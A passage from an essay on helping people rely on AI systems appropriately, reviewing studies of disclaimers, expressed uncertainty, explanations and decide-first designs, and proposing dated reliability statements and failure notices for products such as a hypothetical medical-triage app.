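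Tesla dropped the "Autopilot" feature along with the name, so crash records are unlikely to show whether dropping the name made people more careful. But researchers could repeat the telephone survey with "Full Self-Driving" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to find out whether the extra word changes what drivers think is safe.

### General disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer and two other ways of making people more careful with a chatbot. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

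One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with red or pink highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, and a fourth saw the model's reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the chatbot's.

| Version | Followed the advice when it was right | Rejected the advice when it was wrong |
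|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer improved both figures. The combined improvement was statistically significant, although the rise from 66% to 71% could be due to chance. The disclaimer didn't clearly help with the jars, and none of the three methods made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

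The other two methods made people more sceptical of good and bad advice alike, so whether they help depends on how often the AI is right. If both kinds of wrong choice count equally, the table implies that highlighting helps only when the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements, and leaving out the answer helps only below about 70%. These limits are rough, because the drops in how often people followed good advice could be due to chance. A company that adds such a feature to a weak model should still test it again when the model improves, because the feature may have started to do harm.

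The disclaimer's benefit may not last either. Each person answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore warnings they see all the time. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can even create overconfidence. Its evidence is weak because the 52 respondents rated their own trust in a simulated setting, and the study didn't check whether they had read the disclaimer.

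Chatbots have largely stopped giving medical disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4 still included a disclaimer in 16.5% of its answers.

The decline in disclaimers doesn't prove that users are less safe. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help a reader tell a good answer from a dangerous one. It would probably be better to put warnings where a mistake would do the most harm, such as on an answer that tells someone with a sudden severe headache to rest at home. This is an inference, because the study counted disclaimers but didn't measure what people did after reading them.

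### Showing how certain the AI is

Developers can also have a chatbot indicate how likely each answer is to be right. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. The phrases must therefore have prevented more mistakes than they caused.

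Uncertain wording is most useful when it appears mainly on wrong answers. Language models have some of the information needed to place it there, because they assign a probability to each possible answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches users, in experiments with 301 people and three models.

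When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models had given the right answer the higher probability in about 75% to 78% of pairs. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer in only about 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

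Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the chatbot's wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. People became better at judging which of the chatbot's answers were right, but their own answers didn't become more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside an experiment they could look up the answer or ask a professional, so a chatbot that expresses doubt should also suggest where to check, although the experiment didn't test this advice.

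These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the chatbots of that period rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the chatbots were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The wording may still be a problem with newer models. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines how models and people differ in their use of such phrases. A percentage would be less ambiguous, and a company could test it by checking whether about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right.

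Dashboard symbols can be just as hard to interpret. In another study described by IIHS, 80 people watched videos of a Mercedes display. Most people without training struggled to notice when the automatic steering was inactive. A short briefing helped many notice, but they often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped working. Even with the briefing, most people struggled to understand the display when the car hadn't detected a vehicle ahead. A plain instruction to steer or brake might work better than a missing symbol, though the study didn't compare the two.

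### Explanations and deciding first

An AI can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that explanations may not reduce reliance on wrong answers and might even increase it. In a study of about 200 people, they tested designs that forced users to think, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did.

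People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them. Buçinca and colleagues found that the designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort, so they may do less for the users who most need help.

Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against what they gain from it. A link to the exact paragraph of a court decision lets a lawyer check a claim in a minute, while a page of fluent legal reasoning gives her more to read and perhaps more claims to take on trust.

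Deciding first can also lead people to stick with their own wrong answer. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered first, and people who saw plain advice rejected it in about a third of the cases where it was right. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell whether answering first was the reason. Having people decide first seems sensible when they can often catch the AI's mistakes, as radiologists can, but it might do more harm than good when the AI is much better than its users.

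### A reliability statement with a date

People also have to decide whether to use a system at all. For that they need to know how often it fails, compared with what they would otherwise do. A company could publish a statement like this one, for an imaginary app that advises people how soon to get medical care:

> We tested version 4 of the app in October 2026 with adults writing in English about new physical symptoms. We have not tested it for children, pregnancy or mental health. Of every 100 people who needed care the same day, 6 decided to wait after using the app, compared with 12 after using a search engine. Of every 100 who could safely wait, 20 sought urgent care after using the app, compared with 15 after using a search engine. We will publish new results by April 2027, and before any major update.

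Someone who would otherwise use a search engine can see that the app halves dangerous delays and makes unnecessary urgent visits somewhat more common. If 100 of every 1,000 users need care the same day, the app would prevent 6 dangerous delays and cause 45 unnecessary urgent visits, or 7 to 8 visits for each delay prevented. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff, but a health service with crowded emergency rooms might want the next version to send fewer people in.

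Someone who can phone a nurse learns that the company hasn't compared the app with nurses, and a parent learns that the figures don't apply to children. The label "safe" would leave out both limits. "Experimental" would be just as unhelpful, because it could describe an app that misses 6 urgent cases in 100 or one that misses 60. The company could also keep either label if the next version missed twice as many urgent cases.

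The date protects against both errors. Without it, someone might keep avoiding the app because of a failure that an update fixed, or keep trusting it after an update made it worse. If the company misses its April deadline, the app should show a notice that the figures are out of date.

The reliability statement is based on what people decided after using the app, because testing the software alone can be badly misleading, as the UK experiment with health chatbots showed. An independent body should also check the baseline used for comparison, since a company can make its product look better by choosing a weak one, as the disputes over Tesla's crash comparisons show.

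Existing experiments support parts of this format. In the algorithm aversion experiments, people who saw a model make errors became less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were. An error rate given without a baseline could therefore lead users to choose a worse alternative. But no published experiment seems to have tested a complete dated statement, so the claim that it would improve people's choices is an inference. A company could test it by randomly showing some new users the statement and others a general disclaimer, then comparing how often each group followed right and wrong advice.

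### Announcing failures and improvements

Companies may fear that admitting mistakes, especially stupid-looking ones, will drive users away. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people do diagram tasks with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less, which is reasonable. Errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. But participants saw the errors for themselves, so we can't tell how they would have reacted to being told about them or how long their wariness would have lasted.

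Advice on announcing failures therefore has to be mostly inference. A failure notice should identify the version and the task, and give the number of failures and the number of uses. The maker of the imaginary health app might announce that version 4 told 9 of 300 people with chest pain that they could wait, that the company has switched off advice about chest pain, and that it will publish a new test by March. Users could then stop asking about chest pain but keep using the app for everything else. If the company doesn't know whether the fault affects other symptoms, it should say so, even if many people stop using the app until it finds out.

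Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after a recall meant to stop them from doing so. The company shouldn't call the problem fixed until a test confirms it, because each failed fix gives people a good reason to doubt the next announcement.

A company announcing an improvement should repeat the test that exposed the failure, use the same baseline and report anything that got worse. It should also present the remaining limits as prominently as the improvement. An experiment supports this last recommendation, because its AutonoDrive material contained all the important safety information and still made drivers overconfident.

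People who have stopped using a product are often the ones who most need to hear that it has improved. For example, a carmaker could contact drivers who had switched off a collision warning, offer to run it silently for a month, and then show them when it would have sounded. Drivers could then judge the current version on their own trips without having to trust it first.

Journalists and libraries can help by giving the test date and model version whenever they quote an error rate, and by adding later results to old articles. Few people will read a notice about every update to a product that changes every few weeks, so a company should announce only the changes that affect what users should do and put the rest in the dated statement.
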